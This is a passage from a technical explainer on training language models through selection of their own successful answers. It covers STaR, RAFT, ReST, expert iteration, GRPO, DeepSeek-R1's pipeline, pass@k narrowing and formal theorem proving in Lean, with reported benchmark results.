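Without the hint in step 2, a problem that the model always gets wrong would never contribute to training. The hint makes the model a stronger problem-solver, and the model then learns to do without it, much as an apprentice learns from an expert. STaR keeps the goal and generates a new attempt, which is the reverse of relabeling in goal-reaching tasks, where the attempt stays the same and the goal changes.

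The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On addition problems with up to five digits, it reached 89.5 percent accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 percent for a version that learned to give answers without written steps. Hints sped up the early rounds. The model learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent in a single round.

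The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times as large, which scored 73.0 percent. On GSM8K, the hints added solutions for only 0.5 percent of the training problems, probably because a weak model can be given the answer 42 and still not know which steps lead to it. Writing a plausible argument for a given multiple-choice option is much easier.

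That ease is also a risk, because an argument can reach the right answer without supporting it. In preliminary experiments for a later method, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) found that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning, so they left the hints out.

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, and note that their "expert" is fixed and that they train no value function. They also derive STaR's link to policy gradients, showing that filtering discards the gradient from every failed attempt. STaR departs from the exact gradient by taking several steps on the same batch and by always picking the most probable token instead of sampling.

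The second choice limits exploration, but sampling more randomly made the results worse. It produced more correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps eventually became meaningless. Later methods sample at random with good results, perhaps because their models were better to begin with. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, describes how such training often also harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

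### RAFT and ReST: selecting by a learned score

Many tasks, such as dialogue, have no answer key, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In 2023, the usual next step was to optimize the language model against the reward model's score with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO normally needs four large networks in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen copy for comparison, the reward model and a critic.

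*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced PPO with selection. In each round, the method samples up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, keeps the highest-reward answer to each prompt and fine-tunes the current model on the answers it kept. Sampling, scoring and training happen separately, so only one network has to be in memory at a time. Because the method only ranks answers to the same prompt, the scale of the rewards doesn't matter, as with the elite set in the cross-entropy method. However, it keeps one answer per prompt even if all the answers are bad.

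Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. After fine-tuning on answers that people had preferred, the model had an average reward of 0.77, which RAFT raised to 2.29. PPO reached 2.08, or 2.16 with a setting that made the text less fluent. When people compared answers to 100 prompts, they preferred RAFT over the first PPO model by 66 to 14 and over the second by 44 to 32, and the rest were ties. But the comparison wasn't equal, because memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model.

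Sampling more answers helped, with diminishing returns. With slightly less random sampling, the final reward was 2.18 with 8 answers per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Training converged in 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers, and in 15 to 18 rounds with 8.

The answers can also come from another model. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is smaller and weaker than LLaMA, improved from −1.23 to 0.21 by learning from its own best answers and to 0.74 by learning from LLaMA's. Dong and colleagues trace RAFT to *best-of-K sampling*, which means generating several answers and showing the user only the best. To explain why they collect new answers in every round, they cite the result from offline reinforcement learning that a fixed dataset has to cover whatever the best policy would do.

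A few months later, Google DeepMind applied selection to translation. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the loop into two steps. In a "Grow" step, the model writes several translations of each sentence, which are added to the original human translations. In an "Improve" step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST runs several Improve steps on the same data, raising the threshold each time, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold in the cross-entropy method rises because new samples are better, but ReST raises it on a fixed set of samples, so each step has fewer examples. To avoid overfitting, each step continues training the model from the previous step at a lower learning rate.

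On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward on a 100-point scale developed as follows:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filter | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Nearly all the gain from ReST's first Grow step came from filtering. Simply imitating the selected translations worked better than several more elaborate offline methods. PPO used about as much data as one Grow step, but it improved so little over its starting point that its weak result may be specific to this setup. Human raters judged ReST's translations better than those from the model trained only on human translations.

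Gulcehre and colleagues credit *growing-batch* reinforcement learning, which alternates between enlarging a dataset and learning from it, as well as behavior cloning and self-training methods going back to 1965. They mention that a threshold can favor risky choices, but this problem doesn't arise in their work because text generation is deterministic.

### ReST-EM: back to expectation-maximization

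Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks with right and wrong answers. Their method, ReST-EM, samples solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes on them and repeats. They justify it with the expectation-maximization argument behind reward-weighted regression, which they credit to Dayan and Hinton and to Peters and Schaal. They also show that STaR, RAFT and expert iteration fit the same framework but differ in how they produce and weight the samples.

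In practice, the result depends on which model each refit starts from, although in theory it shouldn't, since the target is always the previous policy's successes. ReST continues from the latest model, so side effects of training can build up over rounds. ReST-EM goes back to the base model every time and uses the latest model only to write the solutions. Both approaches did about equally well on the coding benchmark they trained for, but restarting did much better on a second benchmark not used in training. STaR restarts for a similar reason, to avoid overfitting.

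The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on two tasks. MATH contains 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and the introductory part of APPS contains 2,342 programming problems with test cases. Each round sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without that limit, a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time would contribute nine times as many examples as one it solves 10 percent of the time. Most of the training examples would then come from problems the model can already solve.

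Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. On programming, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The mathematics gains were largest on problems the base model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. Easier problems left little room for improvement, while very hard ones probably yielded too few correct solutions.

On MATH, several rounds were slightly better than one large one. The larger model scored 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 after three, compared with 40.3 after a single round with three times as many solutions. On APPS, the second round made results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems.

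Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution per problem for the same set of about 5,000 problems. The model's solutions gave better results. They suspect this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would naturally write.

| Method | Answers sampled per prompt | What it keeps | Start of each refit | Rounds |
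|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | correct answers | original model | up to 46 |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | the best answer | latest model | 10 to 18 |
| ReST | several | answers above a rising threshold | latest model | 1 or 2 Grow steps |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | up to 10 correct answers | original model | up to 3 |

### How "expert iteration" changed its meaning

In the original expert iteration, the expert was a tree search. Singh and colleagues still treat this as a difference from their own method, which they describe as plain sampling, and suggest adding a search in future work. A few months later, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) used "expert iteration" for any method that fine-tunes a model on its own high-scoring answers. By that definition, ReST and RAFT are expert iteration even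 though neither uses a search.

A model with a 20 percent success rate will produce at least one correct answer in ten attempts 89 percent of the time. The model plus a filter therefore solves more problems than the model alone, but it is slower, like the search in Hex. The model then learns from the filtered answers to do in one attempt what used to take ten.

But selecting among sampled answers improves a policy more slowly than a tree search can. In the earlier example with moves A and B, keeping the successes raised B's share only from 1 to 2 percent, while a search could switch to B at once. Selection also can't find answers the policy almost never writes. And because the filter needs the answer key, it can't solve new problems as a tree search can.

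In its newer sense, expert iteration is therefore much closer to success conditioning than to AlphaGo Zero. With unlimited samples and no further filtering, the kept answers have exactly the distribution that success conditioning imitates. In practice, developers often change that distribution, for example by removing duplicates, as Havrilla and colleagues do. If 57 of 60 correct answers are the same and the other three are each unique, each of the four distinct answers gets a quarter of the weight, so the rare solutions count for much more than they would in exact success conditioning.

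### Selection against PPO

Havrilla and colleagues compared this form of expert iteration with PPO on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. Expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per question, removed the wrong ones and the duplicates, and trained from the pretrained model in every round. For GSM8K, they also ran a version in which the models first learned from human-written solutions. These are the success rates when each model gives its single most probable answer, with the smaller model first:

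| | GSM8K, after human solutions | GSM8K, without them | SVAMP, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% and 48% | 5% and 3% | 6% and 5% |
| Expert iteration | 48% and 53% | 31% and 40% | 58% and 69% |
| PPO, rewarded for correct answers | 44% and 51% | 32% and 41% | 44% and 51% |

Expert iteration did better than PPO in two of the three settings, and PPO was ahead by one point in the other. A third method, a return-conditioned policy trained on steps labeled good or bad, scored 45 and 51 percent in the first setting. It often wrote valid steps after a "bad" label, so it hadn't learned to match its steps to the labels.

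Expert iteration needed many more samples than PPO in some setups but not in others. On GSM8K, one round of expert iteration with 96 samples for each of about 7,500 questions takes roughly 700,000 samples, while PPO reached its best results after 30,000 to 60,000. Both took about a day when the models started from human solutions, because PPO generates answers more slowly. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration to 4 samples per question and started without human solutions, it needed the same number of samples as PPO on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. On SVAMP, expert iteration was nearly as sample-efficient as PPO even with 96 samples per question.

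This was surprising because PPO usually needs far fewer samples when a network learns from scratch. Havrilla and colleagues give two explanations. Text is a deterministic environment, so PPO's advantage in random environments doesn't apply. More importantly, neither method explores much, so a better way to learn from discoveries is of little use.

The main evidence is the share of questions for which at least one of 96 attempts is correct. After brief training on human solutions, the smaller model answered 36 percent of questions correctly on the first try and 76 percent within 96 tries. After expert iteration, it answered 48 percent on the first try and 80 percent within 96. So the model became much more reliable on the first try, but it could solve few questions that it couldn't solve before. Both methods converged quickly, and extra rewards for intermediate steps didn't help.

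The runs without human solutions fit this explanation less well. In those runs, expert iteration raised the share of GSM8K questions that the larger model solved within 96 tries from 27 to 83 percent, so the model could solve many questions it couldn't before. But training on human solutions alone had given 84 percent. The loop may have helped the model use a skill it already had from its original training, which is how Havrilla and colleagues interpret the results.

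They expect PPO to have an advantage when a learned reward model replaces the answer key, because PPO limits how far the policy moves and expert iteration doesn't. They cite earlier studies in which PPO was better at satisfying human preferences. The RAFT experiments had the opposite result, though with a restricted version of PPO.

### One stage among several

The reasoning models of 2025 relied mainly on policy gradients. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It improved for much longer than the models of Havrilla and colleagues, which stopped improving after two to five rounds, but it was also far larger and trained on harder problems. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

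For the final model, R1, DeepSeek used selection to deal with such problems, at two points in the training process:

1. Sample solutions from R1-Zero to a few thousand problems and keep those that are correct and readable. A second model rewrites them in a more natural style, people check the results, and the base model trains on them.
2. Run a first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
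3. Sample several solutions per problem from the resulting model and keep only the correct ones. Drop those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This gives about 600,000 examples.
4. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tune on the whole set.
5. Run a second stage of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general tasks.

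DeepSeek calls the third step *rejection sampling*, another name for sampling many answers and discarding the bad ones. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the model before and after the fine-tuning in step 4:

| Benchmark | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
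| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following general instructions) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The round of selection improved mathematics and competitive programming only a little. DeepSeek attributes the large gain in code editing and the smaller gain in instruction following to the general and software-engineering data in step 4. These scores don't show what the selected solutions contributed on their own, because the two kinds of data were mixed. Selection was still useful because a filter can apply a criterion such as readability even if the earlier reward ignored it, and because a single fine-tuning run can combine reasoning with other skills.

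*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, calls R1's recipe the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. It names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following the same recipe.

Selection is also useful when answers are slow to check. A selection method can collect scores over days and then train once, whereas a policy-gradient method needs new scores before nearly every update. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because running the tests took too long, and proposed rejection sampling as one remedy for future versions.

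*ReST-RL* (2025) instead uses selection to choose where new attempts begin. It filters earlier answers by reward and keeps partial solutions as starting points. The model then writes new endings, and a version of GRPO trains it on those instead of having it imitate the old ones. This is practical because resetting to the middle of a solution only requires copying the text. ReST-RL did better than ordinary GRPO on several coding benchmarks.

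## Narrowing and failed attempts in language-model training

Selection improves a policy by using up the differences among its attempts. After three rounds in the three-action task, the policy chose C 79 percent of the time and hardly ever tried A. The usual measure of the remaining variety is *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always takes the same action. In the example, it falls from 1.10 to 0.56. For a language model, researchers compute the entropy of each next-token choice and average it over the tokens of an answer.

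A model can lose variety while its ordinary test score rises. The loss appears when the model gets several attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt at problem $x$ succeeds with probability $p_x$, then

$$\text{pass@}k(x) = 1 - (1 - p_x)^k$$

and the test score is the average over all problems. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

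### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has ten problems and a model has two strategies. One always solves the first nine problems and never the tenth, and the other solves only the tenth. The model can't tell the problems apart, so it uses the first strategy 80 percent of the time on all of them. Success conditioning on all ten problems has this effect:

| Rounds completed | Use of the second strategy | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
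|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 74% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 90% | 90% |

The model gains 16 points with one attempt and loses 9 with ten, which happens only because the problems share strategies. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if each prompt had a separate policy, exact training would never lower the success rate on any of them. (RLVR, or "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", is training on answers that a program can check.) A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on common kinds of problems also changes its answers to rare ones.

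Small samples make this worse. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92 percent of the time. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) argues that such rare correct answers can disappear before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough.

### Training only on successes

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model loses by ignoring its failures. They compared RAFT with several policy-gradient methods, including GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt. If their rewards have an average of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, an answer with reward $r$ gets an advantage of

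$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, within PPO's limits on the size of each change. GRPO uses the group average instead of a critic. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

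Xiong and colleagues also improved RAFT by borrowing two parts of PPO. Their version, RAFT++, multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio exceeds 1.2, the update stops. Each round used 1,024 mathematics problems with four answers per problem. These are average scores on three mathematics tests:

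| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Discarding failures lowered final scores only slightly here. RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other, and it beat PPO on both. It also learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, but its entropy fell much faster too. Once its entropy was low, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it.

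Xiong and colleagues tested whether the lost variety was to blame by raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. A token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before its update stops. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach either limit, so the change helps only the less likely tokens. With the higher limit, the Llama model's entropy was more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

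GRPO's lead over REINFORCE came mainly from prompts where all four answers were wrong. A wrong answer had a reward of −1 in these experiments, so on those prompts REINFORCE pushed the model away from all four answers, with no correct answer to push it toward. Removing those prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. With the all-wrong and all-correct prompts both removed, REINFORCE scored 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO.

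Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main strength is that it ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. One of their results doesn't fit that conclusion well. Subtracting the group average from the rewards also gives those prompts zero weight, yet a version of REINFORCE with only that change earned no higher reward than the original.

### Reducing the weight of old failures

In *off-policy* training, a model learns from answers that an earlier version of it wrote, so training risks pushing it away from recorded failures without limit. A model that learns only from its latest answers soon stops producing a failure that training has made unlikely, and the push against that failure then ends.

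In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux and colleagues solve this by giving each failed answer $\tau$ a weight of

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},\, 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $\pi$ is the current one. Suppose a failure had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote it. If training has since reduced that to 0.001, the failure's weight is 0.1, and it keeps shrinking along with the probability. Successes always have full weight, so a correct answer that has become unlikely can recover. With ordinary policy gradients, the expected push toward such an answer shrinks with its probability.

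In a test of this method, TOPR, Llama 3 8B was trained on 16 recorded answers to each GSM8K problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, but by the end most of its answers were unusable. PPO soon made little progress because it stops learning from an answer once that answer's probability has moved about 20 percent in the intended direction. TOPR kept improving. Training only on the correct answers was stable, but it gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR and left more problems for which the model found few or no correct answers.

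Accuracy peaked when successes made up 10 to 20 percent of the total weight, whether they were 10 or 50 percent of the dataset. Subtracting a constant $c$ from rewards of 1 and −1 changes this share, because successes then have weight $1-c$ and failures $1+c$. If half the answers are correct and $c$ is 0.8, successes have 10 percent of the weight. The usual constant is the average reward, which in that case is 0 and would leave successes with half the weight.

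Le Roux and colleagues then applied this to repeated training. For each problem they sampled 64 answers and kept only the first correct one, then filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent when sampling randomly from all the answers. The procedure helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where correct answers were scarce.

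### Does training add abilities?

Higher accuracy could mean a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to tell these apart. They compared the performance of models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning.

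The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. On the AIME, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

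A model can also get a right answer by guessing, especially with hundreds of attempts. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and there a model is very unlikely to succeed by guessing because its program has to pass a whole set of tests.

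Learning from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. This fits the idea that selection is limited to solutions the model already produces, while a teacher can supply others.

Whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A network gives almost every possible text some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts. With 256 attempts, a model needs a success rate of about 0.27 percent per attempt to have a 50 percent chance of solving a problem. If training raised a model's success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the model would have gained a new ability for practical purposes, even if it had given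 the solution some probability before training.

Liu set out to settle the dispute with a theorem that treats training as a gradual shift of probability among a fixed set of strategies. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some other problem, as in the ten-problem example. The original model overtakes the trained one at large $k$ if, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average overall.

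The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy is good at nearly everything. In Liu's example, two specialized strategies each solve their own problem every time, the other's problem 90 percent of the time and a third problem half the time. A general strategy solves the three problems with probabilities of 0.96, 0.96 and 1. If the model switches from a 60–40 mixture of the specialized strategies to the general one, the success rates go from 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5 to 0.96, 0.96 and 1, so none of them falls. Liu nevertheless concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. That goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a fixed set of strategies and so can't show whether training creates new ones.

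The strongest recent counterexample comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3 percent of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7 percent before. It solved more problems with eight attempts than the earlier version did with 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only 1 that the earlier version solved. The gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

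Training on checked answers doesn't always cause narrowing. *AuXSpec* cites an earlier finding that long training extends a model's abilities most where the model starts out weak. This is consistent with Havrilla and colleagues' runs without human solutions, in which the model became able to solve many more problems within 96 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice and order of problems also matter. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but it may become able to solve that problem after training on easier ones.

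### Adding variety or preserving it

The cross-entropy method stalled on Tetris until Szita and Lőrincz added variance after each refit. The closest equivalent for a language model is raising the *temperature*, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's, so low entropy is only part of the problem.

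This differed somewhat from the Tetris remedy because the extra randomness came after training, when selection could no longer keep the useful changes. Random changes are also less likely to be useful in text than in Tetris. A small change to the 21 weights of a Tetris controller gives another working controller, while a few random tokens in the middle of a proof usually ruin it.

Most remedies for language models therefore try to preserve variety instead of adding it, much as Kroese and colleagues slowed the shrinking of the variance. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO's limit on probability changes to ordinary imitation of recorded solutions. Without the limit, entropy dropped after each pass through the data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the limit scored slightly lower after imitation than one trained without it (47.0 against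 48.0), but slightly higher after subsequent reinforcement learning (53.3 against 52.4).

Another approach uses a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from its original version. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that weights each training example by the model's current probability of producing it. Examples the model already favors become more likely and then count even more, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. On medical questions, the method lowered the average score from 31.4 to 29.2, but with a KL penalty the score rose to 42.0. Such penalties don't always preserve variety. In one test by Yue and colleagues, a KL penalty hardly changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much worse.

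Zhou suggests applying reinforcement only to prompts for which the original model gives enough correct answers, and keeping the model close to its original behavior on the others. In a study with 3,000 prompts, this preserved rare correct answers that ordinary GRPO lost. However, Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, forbidding worse performance on any problem also eliminates the entire gain in pass@1.

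It is also possible to train for success within several attempts, the subject of *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). The slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate $p$ is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For eight attempts, the slope of pass@8 with respect to the success rate is 0.06 at a success rate of 50 percent and 6.9 at 2 percent. A small improvement on the harder problem therefore counts about 110 times as much as an equal improvement on the easier one, whereas under pass@1 both would count equally.

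None of this helps if the model never finds a correct answer. For such problems, *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the model the right answer and has it write an explanation, as STaR did with its hints. The method favors explanations that the model is fairly likely to write and that make the right answer more probable. On the hardest MATH problems, training with these explanations worked better than training with expert solutions. This remedy is the most similar to adding variance in Tetris, because it produces attempts that the policy would hardly ever make on its own.

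### The cross-entropy method for agents

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. That is easy for a mathematics problem, but an agent investigating a break-in on a live computer network can't restore the network and try again. PPO doesn't need repeated attempts, but its critic is usually another large model. *Follow the Winners*, de Vries and colleagues' adaptation of the cross-entropy method, needs neither repeated attempts nor a critic because it compares new attempts with old ones.

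The method draws its small random groups from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent attempts that discards the oldest as new ones arrive. The model then imitates the best of each group, with a KL penalty to prevent large changes. If each group were the entire buffer, the selection rule would be the ordinary cutoff of the cross-entropy method. If each group consisted of fresh answers to one prompt and only the best answer were kept, the method would be RAFT.

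If the method keeps the best of every five attempts and there are no ties, the top attempt in a large buffer gets five times the average weight and the median attempt gets 0.31 times the average. An attempt can lose influence without immediately disappearing from the training data, which should slow the loss of variety.

A formula shows how the groups limit the method's preference for risk. Suppose an option has an average score of $\mu$ and noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, the method treats the option roughly as if it always earned

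$$t + (\mu - t)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

where $t$ is the typical score needed to be among the best in a group and $s$ measures how much that score varies from group to group. If $t$ is 5 and $s$ is 3, an option with an average of 0 and noise of 4 counts as if it were worth 2. More noise moves this value toward 5 but never beyond. Exponential weights with a temperature of 1 would value the same option at $\sigma^2/2 = 8$, with no upper limit as the noise grows. The formula also works against noisy options that are better than the threshold, since noise moves their value down toward $t$.

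On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares, the method used groups of five and a buffer of 2,000 attempts. When it kept the best one or two, it learned about as fast as GRPO and PPO and reached about the same final success rate over five runs. It needed one or two GPUs, compared with two for GRPO and four for PPO.

When the method kept the best three attempts in each group, the success rate peaked at around 40 percent and then collapsed. This happened because rewards were either 0 or 1. If 40 percent of the attempts in the buffer are successes, 68 percent of the groups contain fewer than three, so the method fills the remaining places with failures and imitates those too. This adds more failures to the buffer, which makes the problem worse. When the method keeps only the best attempt, it imitates a failure in only 8 percent of the groups.

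In the second test, a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. The new method answered 35.5 percent of more than 50,000 test questions correctly, compared with 33.6 percent for GRPO and 32.5 percent for PPO in another team's published experiments. De Vries and colleagues claim only that their method matches these results.

### Luck returns

Writing text is deterministic, but an agent's results also depend on websites, databases and other programs. A page may fail to load, or a fault may disappear by itself.

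Suppose an agent has to repair a server. Restarting it works 20 percent of the time, and reading the logs and fixing the cause works 50 percent of the time. If the agent tries each approach once, there is a 10 percent chance that only the restart works, in which case imitation teaches the agent to restart servers. With rewards of 0 or 1, many attempts would correct this, because the better approach succeeds more often. But agents' attempts can be long and expensive, so there may be few of them. The agent can then imitate a lucky attempt repeatedly while it remains in the buffer.

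When attempts at different tasks are compared, selection also depends on luck in which task each attempt was given. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but the groups in *Follow the Winners* can mix easy and hard tasks. A routine success on an easy task then displaces a good but unsuccessful attempt at a hard one, so the model trains more on easy tasks.

With graded scores, even unlimited attempts may not help, because ranking can favor a risky action over a reliable one with a higher average score. De Vries and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty due to permanent randomness in the environment. If the agent knows too little about an option, giving it extra weight encourages exploration, and the agent learns the option's value from further attempts. If the environment is random, the extra weight remains, and the policy ends up with a lower average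 score than the best available. They therefore consider their method less suitable for environments with a lot of this randomness.

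## Search, critics and checkers in language-model training

STaR, RAFT and GRPO all train on answers that the model wrote from start to finish without looking ahead. In Hex and Go, the training targets came from a tree search that tested several moves in a position before choosing one, which made them much better than targets chosen without looking ahead. Tree search also seems suited to text, because a program can easily return to the middle of a solution. But it also requires a way to determine which steps are valid and which unfinished attempts are promising. Formal proof is the kind of text closest to a board game in both respects.

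### Expert iteration in a proof assistant

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the user proves a theorem by entering commands called *tactics*. Lean displays a list of goals still to be proved, and each tactic either changes the list or fails with an error. For example, an induction tactic replaces a claim about all natural numbers with two goals, the base case and the induction step. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

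*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to a 774-million-parameter language model that writes Lean tactics. The expert was a *best-first search*, which is simpler than the tree search used in Go. It picks the most promising unfinished state, has the model generate eight tactics, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting states to its list. It repeats this up to 512 times per theorem. A critic ranks the states by predicting how many more tactics the proof will take.

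In each round, the program searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Polu and colleagues then retrained the original model on human-written proofs and on the tactics from all the proofs found so far, with duplicates removed. They also trained the critic on goals that successful searches had visited but not proved, treating these as dead ends, although some may have been provable.

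After eight rounds of search and retraining, the success rate on new Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent with one search per theorem. For comparison, Polu and colleagues also kept searching with the first model without retraining it. Retraining gave clearly better results, even after they adjusted for its extra computation.

A theorem prover has no opponent that improves along with it, so its problems have to provide the range of difficulty that self-play provides in Go. To test this, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to seven different depths. They gave the model proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy inequalities. With expert iteration, the model learned enough from its proofs of easier inequalities to eventually prove 6 of the 800 at the greatest depth, while search without retraining proved none.

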